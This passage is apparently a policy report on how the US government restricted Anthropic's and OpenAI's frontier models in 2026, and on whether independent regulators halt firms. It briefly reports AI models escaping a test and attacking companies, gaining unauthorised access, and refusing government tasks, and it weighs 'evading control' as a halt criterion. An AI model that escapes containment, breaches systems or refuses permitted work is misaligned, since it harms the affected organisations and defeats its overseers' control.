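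The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about motive on 25 September. By two votes to one, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk, and that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the dangers. The majority especially worried that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

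Lin had found that Anthropic cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it. That resolves the concern about remote sabotage, but Katsas was also concerned about restrictions that Anthropic builds into a model beforehand. Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. However, the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and at least one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, happened because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version.

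Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes and actions. Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors and one designation. The appeals court upheld only the other designation. The Pentagon had stressed this distinction before the appeals court ruled, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). A narrow exclusion from military systems could be lawful even if the wider punishment was not, but the courts still disagree about the same officials' motives in the same dispute.

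The judges' politics may have influenced their rulings. Trump appointed both judges in the appeals majority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), and President Biden appointed Lin. But the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, is also a Republican appointee.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Frazier (2026) argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

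The Supreme Court has left room for both approaches. In 2018 it upheld Trump's travel ban mainly on the stated security grounds, despite his hostile remarks about Muslims. A year later it rejected as contrived the Commerce Department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* uses the Anthropic case to argue for reconciling the two decisions. If other judges follow Katsas, a halt order with a plausible security reason would probably survive a lawsuit even when officials had publicly insulted the firm, whether the order was justified or vindictive.

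Even a sympathetic judge may rule too late to help. Lin granted the March injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, which was fast for a court, but the June export order lasted only slightly longer than that.

### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would limit GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest and most powerful model, to customers the US government had cleared (AP, 2026). The administration had asked it to stagger the release (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Hours later Anthropic announced that the government would let it supply Mythos 5 to a small group again (AP, 2026). By that night, each company could offer its most powerful model only to customers the government had approved.

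But OpenAI was legally free to refuse, whereas Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties. OpenAI also had less to lose by agreeing, because delaying a release is easier than withdrawing a product customers already depend on. And it had just seen what happened when Anthropic refused. Its agreement is therefore weak evidence that it was naturally more cooperative than Anthropic.

Officials may prefer a request because it is quick and can be tailored to one model. It is also almost impossible to challenge, because a court has no order to review and the government does not have to state its grounds or say when the restriction will end.

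In September OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's own standards in alignment tests. By her account, the company made the decision itself, so the case doesn't show how officials would have treated OpenAI if it had insisted on releasing the model.

### Who decided which customers got access?

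Officials extended this control over customers in July. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models from both companies. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, which gives defenders early access to its models, and OpenAI had chosen the members of Daybreak, a similar programme. According to Quartz (2026), a new central clearinghouse called Gold Eagle has authority to pick the partners.

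The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's anonymous sources disagreed. Both may have been right in a sense. No published rule required the companies to submit their lists, but after the June export order a company would have had to be very confident to refuse.

The two rivals at least faced the same demand, and both helped shape the framework for the pre-release reviews that Trump had ordered on 2 June. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic saw a draft and sent edits in late July, according to Fortune (2026). Mitchell reported that during a review of up to 30 days, developers would have to limit their own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several offices would take part, which might make it harder for one hostile official to single out a firm.

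Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had decided not to publish the framework. Companies that officials had not invited to the August meetings did not know what it contained. By then, the biggest inequality may have been that the leading developers could comment on rules that smaller ones could not read.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI division

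On 5 May the government announced agreements to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, now SpaceX's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements, and Meta was not among the new signatories. Aruba Today's *U.S. to assess new AI models before their release* describes the new agreements as a shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. Company sources told Axios that the leading labs were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

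The reports of the June restrictions name only Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials have not explained why they did not restrict other companies. Perhaps no other company was about to release a model as good at hacking. Another restriction may also remain secret, because Commerce does not publish is-informed letters and a company may prefer not to disclose a request.

| When (2026) | Measure | Firms publicly named | Did it bind them? |
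|---|---|---|---|
| March | Exclusion from military systems | Anthropic | Yes |
| May | Agreements to test new models | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | No |
| June | Export order | Anthropic | Yes |
| June | Staggered release to cleared customers | OpenAI | No |
| July | Government choice of early users | Anthropic, OpenAI | Officially no |
| August | Meetings on the review framework | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others | No |
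| September | White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Only morally |
| Autumn | FTC demands for documents | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes, but they could keep selling models |

The Justice Department's support for xAI's lawsuit against Colorado helped one developer, but it is poor evidence of favouritism because the administration opposed such state laws in general.

### Hostility, real differences or inexperience?

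If hostility to Anthropic explains the difference, we would expect officials to have treated the company more harshly than its rivals in similar circumstances, and to have kept doing so after it cooperated. The events of February fit the first part well. Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's politics, and their bans reached far beyond any military need. The Pentagon reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in early June (Miller 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*), about a week before Commerce sent its letter. Anthropic later found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws that had alarmed officials, yet Commerce restricted only Anthropic's models.

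Events after June fit much less well with the idea that the administration was looking for an excuse to punish Anthropic. In July OpenAI admitted that its software had escaped a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and later that its models had targeted three more companies. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to organisations, according to AFP. These cases were a much better excuse than the flaw in Fable, but no new export order became public. Trump told reporters that he did not want restrictions to leave the country "second to China". Anthropic also took part in the August consultation and signed the September accord.

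A second explanation is that the companies themselves differed. On this account, officials used binding measures only against a firm that refused to cooperate, and would have done the same to any other firm that refused. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles wrote in May that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). The record is consistent with this explanation. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and later declined to withdraw Fable, and both times a binding measure followed within hours or days. OpenAI agreed to stagger GPT-5.6 and received no order. Anthropic's models were also exceptionally good at hacking, which gave officials a reason to look at them first.

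This explanation works better for June than for February. Anthropic's refusal to sell on the Pentagon's terms justifies buying from another company, which is roughly what happened when OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break, but it does not justify trying to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. Cooperation is also different from safety. If a firm can avoid an order by quickly agreeing to whatever officials ask, a cooperative firm with a dangerous model could be treated better than a careful firm that argues.

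The last possibility is that officials were learning as they went. If so, their methods should have become more regular over time, with problems caught before a release and every leading developer treated similarly. This explanation fits the summer's events best. In early June officials examined Fable, let it launch, and banned it three days later. By the end of the month they were asking OpenAI to limit a model at its release, and in August they had a written framework. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) relays a Politico report that the sudden change left some in the industry wishing for Biden-style regulation. That suggests general confusion more than a campaign against one company. But inexperience can't explain the insults in February or why the Pentagon was still defending its designation in September.

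The most likely explanation combines all three. The Pentagon had a real disagreement with Anthropic and punished the company far more than the disagreement required. In June officials had little experience judging such a model and little trust in the company, so they gave it hours when they might have given another firm days. Over the summer they built a routine that covered Anthropic and OpenAI alike. Departments within the administration also had different interests, and other officials still wanted to use Mythos despite Hegseth's feud with Anthropic.

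### What so few cases can't settle

The comparison rests on only one halt order and one known request, which differ in almost every important respect. Fable was already on sale, while GPT-5.6 was not. Anthropic had already fought with the Pentagon, faced a reported flaw, and had a chief executive who argued back. OpenAI answered its request after seeing the order against Anthropic, so the two cases are not independent. With so many differences and only two cases, no one can work out how much each difference contributed.

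A better test would be a company on good terms with the White House refusing a request to hold back a model as capable as Fable. If officials sent that company the same letter, the cooperation explanation would look much stronger. If they let it release the model, hostility would better explain what happened in June. No such refusal had become public by early December.

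## Do independent regulators stop firms that politically controlled ones would spare?

Legal independence probably helps a regulator resist a minister, but nobody has shown that it leads to orders as rare and costly as halting a leading AI firm. Studies of everyday enforcement find that agencies' behavior shifts when their leadership changes, even when the law partly protects them. In actual halts, the formally independent bodies acted against foreign firms. The agencies that stopped American firms at home had less protection from politics and usually acted only after people had been hurt.

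### Enforcement after a change of leadership

Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 promising lighter regulation, which gave researchers a natural test of political control. In *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Wood and Waterman (1991) tracked the output of seven US agencies from the late Carter years into the early Reagan years. They looked for changes that followed political events, such as a new agency head or a budget cut. If an agency's inspections had been steady for years and fell soon after a new head arrived, the appointment was a likely cause.

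All seven agencies, including independent commissions such as the FTC, responded to political control. Appointments mattered more than budgets, new laws, signals from Congress or reorganisations. Fixed terms and removal protection can delay a president's appointments, but they don't prevent them. The method can't easily separate the effects of changes that happen at the same time, and a great deal changed in Washington in 1981.

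A more recent example is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. It has up to five commissioners on staggered terms, with no more than three from one party, and people have long treated it as independent. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it brought 56 enforcement actions against public companies and their subsidiaries. According to NYU Stern's *SEC Enforcement Actions Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries Drop by 30%* (2025), it brought 52 of them before its Democratic chair, Gary Gensler, left in January. The new leadership brought the other four in the following eight months.

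In its first full year under Paul Atkins, the SEC brought 16 enforcement actions against public companies. Randall (2026), in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*, reported that this was the lowest number since the data began in fiscal 2010, below the previous low of 37. The median settlement also fell, from $4 million to $1 million.

The SEC offers a partial explanation for the fall. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it describes an "unprecedented rush" to bring cases before the presidential inauguration, which would have inflated Gensler's total, and a deliberate shift towards fraud cases, which can take two years or more to produce results. The SEC's total across all kinds of defendants fell less far, to 348 actions, and its leaders say they do not judge success by counting cases, according to WilmerHale's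 *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

If the SEC is right, the numbers should recover in 2027 or 2028. Enforcement usually dips when the leadership changes, but this was the weakest first full year under any new leadership since at least fiscal 2013. The SEC also brought no foreign bribery cases against public companies, for the first time in the data. In February 2025 Trump had told the Justice Department to pause its enforcement of the foreign bribery law, so the SEC's record matched an instruction he had given to a different agency.

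Gensler stepped down, so Trump could change the SEC's leadership without dismissing anyone. The fall therefore shows how much a president can achieve through ordinary appointments, but we can learn little from it about the 2025 dismissals at other agencies.

Evidence on those agencies comes mostly from Public Citizen, a campaign group that is also one of the plaintiffs trying to block frontier AI development. In *Canceled Corporate Enforcement*, Claypool (2026) counted 159 investigations, lawsuits and other actions, involving 166 companies, that Trump inherited from Biden and that agencies dropped or froze in his first year. The Justice Department, which the president controls directly, accounted for 53. The SEC (30), the FTC (11) and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (10), which people usually call independent, accounted for another 51. Trump had dismissed Democratic commissioners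 at the FTC and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

These counts can't show which kind of agency retreated further, because Claypool does not compare them with the number of cases each agency had open. Claypool also found that a third of the companies had ties to the administration, such as donations to Trump's inauguration. But many large companies donate to inaugurations, and the report gives no comparable figure for similar companies whose cases continued. Claypool acknowledges that some of the companies may have broken no law and that another administration might have dropped some of the cases too. The retreat included technology companies, despite their prominence and technical complexity. Public Citizen's *Trump Puts Big Tech Above the Law Amid Industry’s Billion-Dollar Influence Campaign* found that, within six months, the administration had dropped or halted a third of the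 actions against technology companies that the report tracked.

One item on Claypool's list closely resembles a halt order. Under Biden, US customs officials barred imports from Central Romana, a sugar producer in the Dominican Republic, over suspected forced labour. Under Trump, they lifted the ban. A company controlled by a family that partly owns the producer had given $1 million to a group supporting Trump's campaign. The timing doesn't prove that the donation mattered, but the case shows that an order to stop can end after an election.

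The effect of the dismissals on enforcement will be hard to isolate. At the FTC, Trump was about to get a Republican majority anyway, so many of the same decisions would probably have followed a little later. The Supreme Court's ruling on dismissals is also less than six months old.

### What legal protection does in practice

An agency can be legally independent and still do what the government wants. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, tested how closely legal independence matches independence in practice, using 87 regulators in 17 West European countries. The regulators covered seven sectors, including competition, energy, telecoms and financial markets.

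Hanretty and Koop could not observe political pressure directly, so they looked at how often agencies changed their heads. They collected the dates in office of 321 chief executives and calculated two figures for each agency. V is the share of changes of government that a new agency head followed within six months. T is one divided by the average number of years that a head stayed. They put both figures on a common scale, on which zero is the average and one unit is a standard deviation, and combined them:

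actual independence = 1 − (V + T) ÷ 2.

Suppose a quarter of changes of government brought an agency a new head, and its heads served four years on average. These figures are worse than average by about 1.14 and 0.5 standard deviations, respectively. The agency's score is 1 − (1.14 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.18, compared with an average of 1.

They then compared these scores with the protections in each agency's statute. Legal independence predicted independence in practice, but only modestly. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the statute raised the score by about 0.2, while a similar improvement in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and Britain, raised it more than twice as much. Moving from the weakest statute in the sample to the strongest would close only about half the gap between Greece's financial regulator and Germany's.

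The result is also fragile. Before Hanretty and Koop adjusted for differences between countries, legal and actual independence were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. When they counted new agency heads within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the effect of legal independence fell just short of statistical significance, even at the loosest threshold commonly used.

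Long tenure also doesn't prove that a regulator acts independently, since a chief executive who never annoys a minister may stay for many years and score well. Hanretty and Koop checked the longest-serving heads in their study for this and found little sign of subservience. They also describe regulators who suffered for being difficult. In Portugal, the government declined to reappoint the head of the competition authority after rows over his aggressive action against former state-owned utilities. He served his full term, so his legal protection worked as written. But a regulator who wants another term has a reason to avoid such rows, which is an argument for long, non-renewable terms.

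American evidence suggests that losing removal protection can take years to affect a regulator. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the removal protection of the board that oversees company auditors. In *Testing the Independence Hypothesis*, Jones, Lindley and Smith (2025) measured how the rate of early departures from the board changed relative to a comparison group. They found no effect for eight years, but from June 2018 to March 2023 the risk of an early departure was 373% higher than it would otherwise have been.

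Their explanation is that the parties agreed about the board at first, so nobody wanted to remove its members, and the missing protection mattered only once the board became a partisan issue. Eight years is a long delay, and with only one agency to study, something else could have caused the later departures. But if the explanation is right, protection for AI regulators would matter most after the parties had begun to disagree about the danger, when Congress would be least likely to pass a law creating it.

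### Firms with political connections

A firm facing a regulator that is independent of the president can still find help elsewhere. Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, found that companies with long-term political ties, built through campaign contributions and lobbying, were less likely to face SEC enforcement and paid lower penalties when they did. Contributions worked best when they went to politicians in a strong position to put pressure on the SEC, and lobbying when the company lobbied the SEC directly or hired lobbyists who had worked there.

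Congress sets the SEC's budget and can call its chair to a hearing, so commissioners had reason to listen to senators even when the president could not easily dismiss them. An AI regulator with strong removal protection but no funding of its own would be open to the same pressure from legislators.

Correia's findings do not prove that politicians blocked justified cases, because companies that invest in political influence may also hire better lawyers or keep better accounts. Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, found that the SEC reviewed politically connected companies' filings more often, raised more issues and used more senior staff. They concluded that this did not fit the idea of a captured agency.

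Both findings could be true. Politicians are more likely to intervene when a regulator's action would cost a company a lot, and an enforcement action can cost far more than a letter with questions about the company's accounts. A halt order is among the more expensive actions. If the same pattern held for AI, officials might test a well-connected firm's models thoroughly and still not stop the firm.

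A government may also protect a company that has no special political connections. *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015) summarises another study by Heese, who argues that political influence can reflect what voters want. Heese found that the SEC was less likely to take enforcement action against large employers, apparently because voters care about jobs. A ban on lobbying would not remove this protection, and a company whose model millions of people use every day would probably benefit from it even more than a large employer does.

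### From routine cases to a rare order

All of this research concerns frequent decisions or ordinary staff turnover. A halt on a leading AI firm might happen once in several years, and the president would almost certainly hear about it beforehand. Independence could matter more in such a case because the pressure would be stronger, or less because a president who cared enough might use every remaining means of control. Hanretty and Koop found that political importance made no difference to independence, but they measured the importance of the whole ministry responsible for a sector, not of a single decision.

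Counts of enforcement actions also do not separate justified cases from unjustified ones. The 71% fall in actions at the SEC could mean that the agency is sparing guilty companies or that it is leaving innocent ones alone. The SEC's leaders say the agency has stopped bringing weak cases, while their critics say it has stopped bringing strong ones. To settle this, someone would have to judge independently which companies had broken the law.

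### Six halts

Cases in which regulators halted a product are more direct evidence. There are too few for statistical analysis, but they show what regulators did when stopping a product would cost a large company substantial money.

| Halt | Formal independence of the body | Firm | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | High: Parliament elects the members for seven years | Foreign | Four weeks | OpenAI met most of the authority's published conditions |
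| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | High: the same authority | Foreign | No end date | No settlement in the first months |
| Meta's AI training in Brazil, 2024 | Fairly high: fixed terms and removal protection | Foreign | Just over eight weeks | Meta agreed a compliance plan |
| Cruise's driverless cars in California, 2023 | Low: the governor can dismiss the director | Domestic, based in the state | More than 13 months | Cruise's owner closed the robotaxi business |
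| Waymo's freeway driving in California, 2026 | Low: the same department | Domestic, based in the state | Began on 11 November | Still in force a week later |
| Boeing 737 MAX in the United States, 2019 | Mixed: no removal protection, but little review of decisions | Domestic | 20 months | The regulator approved Boeing's changes |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data at the end of March 2023. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT to people in Italy. Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini publicly called the order disproportionate, but the Garante kept it in force. Parliament had elected the Garante's members in 2020, before Salvini's government took office,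 and EU law forbids them to take instructions from ministers.

On 11 April the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the order, with a deadline at the end of the month. OpenAI met most of them and reopened ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April. Other firms could learn from the list what to fix. Commerce gave other AI firms no such list when it halted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked the Chinese company what data it collected and where it stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, although people could reportedly still reach the chatbot through its website. Regulators may struggle to enforce an order against a foreign firm that denies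 their authority, even if the order is easy to issue.

Brazil's data protection authority suspended Meta's use of Brazilians' posts to train AI on 2 July 2024, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day Meta failed to comply. Meta then switched off some of its AI features in the country. The authority lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to tell users about the training, make it easier to refuse and leave out the data of people under 18. President Lula's government also wanted tougher rules for American platforms, so the authority was probably not going against the government's wishes.

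California's Department of Motor Vehicles has much less protection from political control. The governor appoints its director and can dismiss them at will. Governor Gavin Newsom was friendly to the industry. In September 2023 he vetoed a bill that would have required human drivers in heavy self-driving trucks. Ten days later in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

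The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not properly disclosing the dragging. Cruise could still have tested cars in California with a human at the wheel. It never got its driverless permits back, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

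Three years later California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several cars had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. The state acted even though Waymo is much larger than Cruise was and Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had. The ban covered only freeways, and Waymo continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By 30 November it had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops.

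Boeing is the best comparison for a leading AI firm, because it is a huge exporter and defence contractor with influence in both parties. Two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. On 12 March the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it had no basis for grounding the plane, and Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, phoned Trump to defend its safety. The next day Trump announced the grounding himself. The FAA explained that new satellite data and evidence from the crash site had linked the two accidents.

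Political control did not prevent the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, and may have hastened it. The grounding lasted 20 months, even though the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. In December 2019 the FAA's new head, Steve Dickson, rebuked Boeing for pushing an unrealistic timetable for the plane's return. Dickson had no removal protection either. But FAA decisions largely bypass political review, as Selin's scores show, and few politicians would have wanted to be responsible for a third crash.

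### The same product before different regulators

Bodies with low, mixed and high independence all issued halts, but they differ in too many other ways for the table to show how much independence matters. The most independent ones acted against foreign firms, whose workers and shareholders mostly do not vote in Italy or Brazil, while the less independent ones acted against American firms. No data protection authority in the table faced a major employer from its own country, so we can't tell from these cases whether independence would have been enough to stop one.

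Two products came before many regulators at once, which allows a cleaner comparison. One was the 737 MAX. China's aviation authority, which answers to the Chinese government, grounded it first, on 11 March. The British and EU regulators followed on the 12th, and Canada's transport minister on the 13th, a few hours before the FAA. Formal independence does not explain this order, because the Chinese authority and the Canadian minister both acted before the FAA. The manufacturer was foreign to all of them except the FAA.

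By contrast, regulators with equal legal protection made very different decisions about ChatGPT. Every national data protection authority in the EU works under the same law, with the same guarantee of independence and the same power to ban data processing, but in spring 2023 only Italy's used that power against ChatGPT. Others opened inquiries or joined an EU task force. Helen Dixon, then Ireland's data protection commissioner, warned against "rushing into prohibitions that really aren't going to stand up". The personal judgement of whoever led each authority probably mattered a lot.

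Visible harm explains some stop orders that the regulator's independence does not. California acted against Cruise after a serious injury, and the FAA acted after two crashes. The Waymo order did not follow any injuries, but drivers and police officers could see the cars driving badly. The Italian and Brazilian authorities acted on legal breaches that most users would never have noticed, and stopping a foreign service cost their own economies little. The June 2026 order does not fit this pattern, because Commerce has almost no formal independence and stopped an American firm before any known harm, though the administration had already been fighting with that firm.

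A clear power to suspend also matters. A driverless car needs a permit in California, and the rules let the Department of Motor Vehicles suspend that permit immediately when public safety requires it. The department did not have to win a lawsuit before suspending Cruise's permit, and Cruise had accepted this condition by applying. Brazilian and EU data law and American aviation law give authorities similar powers. No US law gives officials a comparable power over AI models.

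Most of the halts were also narrow. The Garante's order applied in one country, the California department let Waymo keep operating on city streets, and Brazil's authority restricted one use of data. None of the six orders stopped a company from developing its next product. Narrow orders are easier for officials to sign and for ministers to tolerate.

### When regulators held back

Studying only cases in which a regulator halted a product can hide the effect of independence. Suppose independent regulators face ten dangerous products and halt three, while politically controlled regulators face thirty and also halt three. A list of halts would show three for each group, even though the independent regulators were three times as likely to act. A fair test would also include the dangerous products that regulators didn't halt.

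In one of the best-documented examples, the FAA warned pilots after the first 737 MAX crash but let the plane fly while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The plane kept flying until the second crash, three months later. This resembles the AI cases that worry people most, because officials had a credible estimate of serious danger but could not be sure the harm would occur.

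It is less clear that politics caused the delay. No published record shows a president or secretary telling the FAA to let the plane keep flying in those months. The agency relied heavily on Boeing's engineers, some of whom did certification work on the FAA's behalf, and it expected the software fix to arrive in time. An FAA head protected from removal would have depended on the same engineers.

A comparison within California is also evidence against the idea that more independent regulators are always more willing to stop firms. The state's Public Utilities Commission is better protected from political control than its motor vehicle department. Commissioners serve six-year terms, and only a two-thirds vote of both houses of the legislature can remove them. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo sell driverless rides around the clock throughout San Francisco,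 despite objections from the city's fire department. One of the three commissioners in favor had been a lawyer at Cruise. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the motor vehicle department asked Cruise to halve its fleet. The commission suspended Cruise's permit in October, but only after the department had acted.

The motor vehicle department has held back too. In 2022 it accused Tesla of exaggerating what its driver-assistance software could do. In December 2025 an administrative judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla did so, and the department suspended neither licence. Tesla's factory in Fremont employs thousands of people, which may have influenced the decision. But misleading advertising is a weaker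 reason for a sudden halt than an injured pedestrian, and the department got the marketing changes it wanted by threatening suspension.

The federal car safety regulator, whose head the president can dismiss at will, was similarly gentle with Tesla. It opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot system in 2021 and later linked misuse of the system to at least 13 fatal crashes. In December 2023 Tesla agreed to a recall that added warnings to about two million cars but let drivers keep using Autopilot. Switching off Autopilot would have been much harder than it was for California to stop Cruise, because carmakers do not need the federal regulator's permission to sell such a system. To force a recall, the regulator must prove a safety defect, in court if necessary.

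Ireland is an especially useful comparison with Brazil because its data protection commission dealt with the same Meta plan in the same summer. Meta runs its European business from Dublin and is an important employer and taxpayer there. The commission has the same guarantee of independence as the Garante, but in June 2024 it asked Meta to delay training its AI on Europeans' posts instead of issuing an order. Meta agreed and did not start until late May 2025. The request delayed the training for about 11 months, while Brazil's formal suspension lasted eight weeks.

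Meta risked a fine if it defied the Irish commission, which can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover and had already fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023. In August 2024 the commission also went to court to stop the social network X, another firm based in Dublin, from using Europeans' posts to train its Grok chatbot, and X agreed to suspend the training within days. A search limited to halt orders would miss both of these pauses, as well as cases in which a regulator decided to do nothing, which rarely become public. The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes became known only because a congressional committee investigated after the second crash.

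## What would make an order to stop depend less on the government of the day?

Two days before the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that officials should treat frontier models like aircraft, requiring tests and blocking or reversing the release of any model that fails them. He wanted to limit the power to four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted protection "against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

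The June order had no such protection, and Rozenshtein concluded that Congress should set standards and a defined process for switching models off. Two detailed drafts now exist, and both would do more to prevent unjustified halts than to make justified ones happen.

### A statute with published criteria

The main proposal in Congress is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For the first time, a US official would have an explicit power to stop training.

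The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", where "imminent" means present or impending. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped someone make or release a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

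In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. The order would last at most 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify it. A longer halt would need a final order with written findings. That order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding on current facts. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it.

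If this had been the law in June, Commerce would have had to tell Anthropic what would end the halt and send Congress a copy of the order within three days. It would also have had to publish its reasons for lifting the order, but not the order itself. The halt might still have lasted just as long. Courts could not have reviewed a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, so 18 days would have passed before a judge could look at the evidence.

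The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would help confine halts to their stated grounds, but officials might still restrict a model for other reasons. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was about foreign military intelligence getting hold of the models. A future Secretary could give the same reason and argue that export controls still applied.

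The bill does less to make a halt last. Each order expires, so a president who wanted to help a company could let it lapse. The bill does least to ensure that a halt happens. The Secretary "may" issue an order but does not have to, however dangerous the model, and "shall" lift one once its conditions are met.

Congress could change "may" to "shall" and let someone sue when the Secretary fails to act. American courts usually leave enforcement decisions to agencies, but in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court accepted that Congress can limit that discretion. The Secretary could still avoid the duty by never finding that a risk was imminent, and the government would probably argue that such a duty invades the president's executive power. A smaller duty, such as answering any qualified warning in public within a few days, would be easier to defend. It wouldn't force a halt, but it would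 prevent the Secretary from dropping the matter quietly.

The bill went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing their own bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026).

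### A judge's approval before the halt

On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Under this draft, Commerce could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk, with thresholds for deaths and damage like those in the FRONTIER Act. No other agency or official could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

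| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| When a judge can first review the evidence | After a final order, up to 45 days into the halt | Before the halt starts |
| Weight given to Commerce's view | Judge may overturn only an unreasonable or unlawful order | None |
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence from Commerce | Certify themselves and register |
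| State laws | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

The case for involving a judge is that the government would have to put its evidence on record before its order could harm a company. In June, Commerce would have had to show a judge that one way around Fable's safeguards threatened imminent harm on a huge scale, and on the public evidence it would probably have lost.

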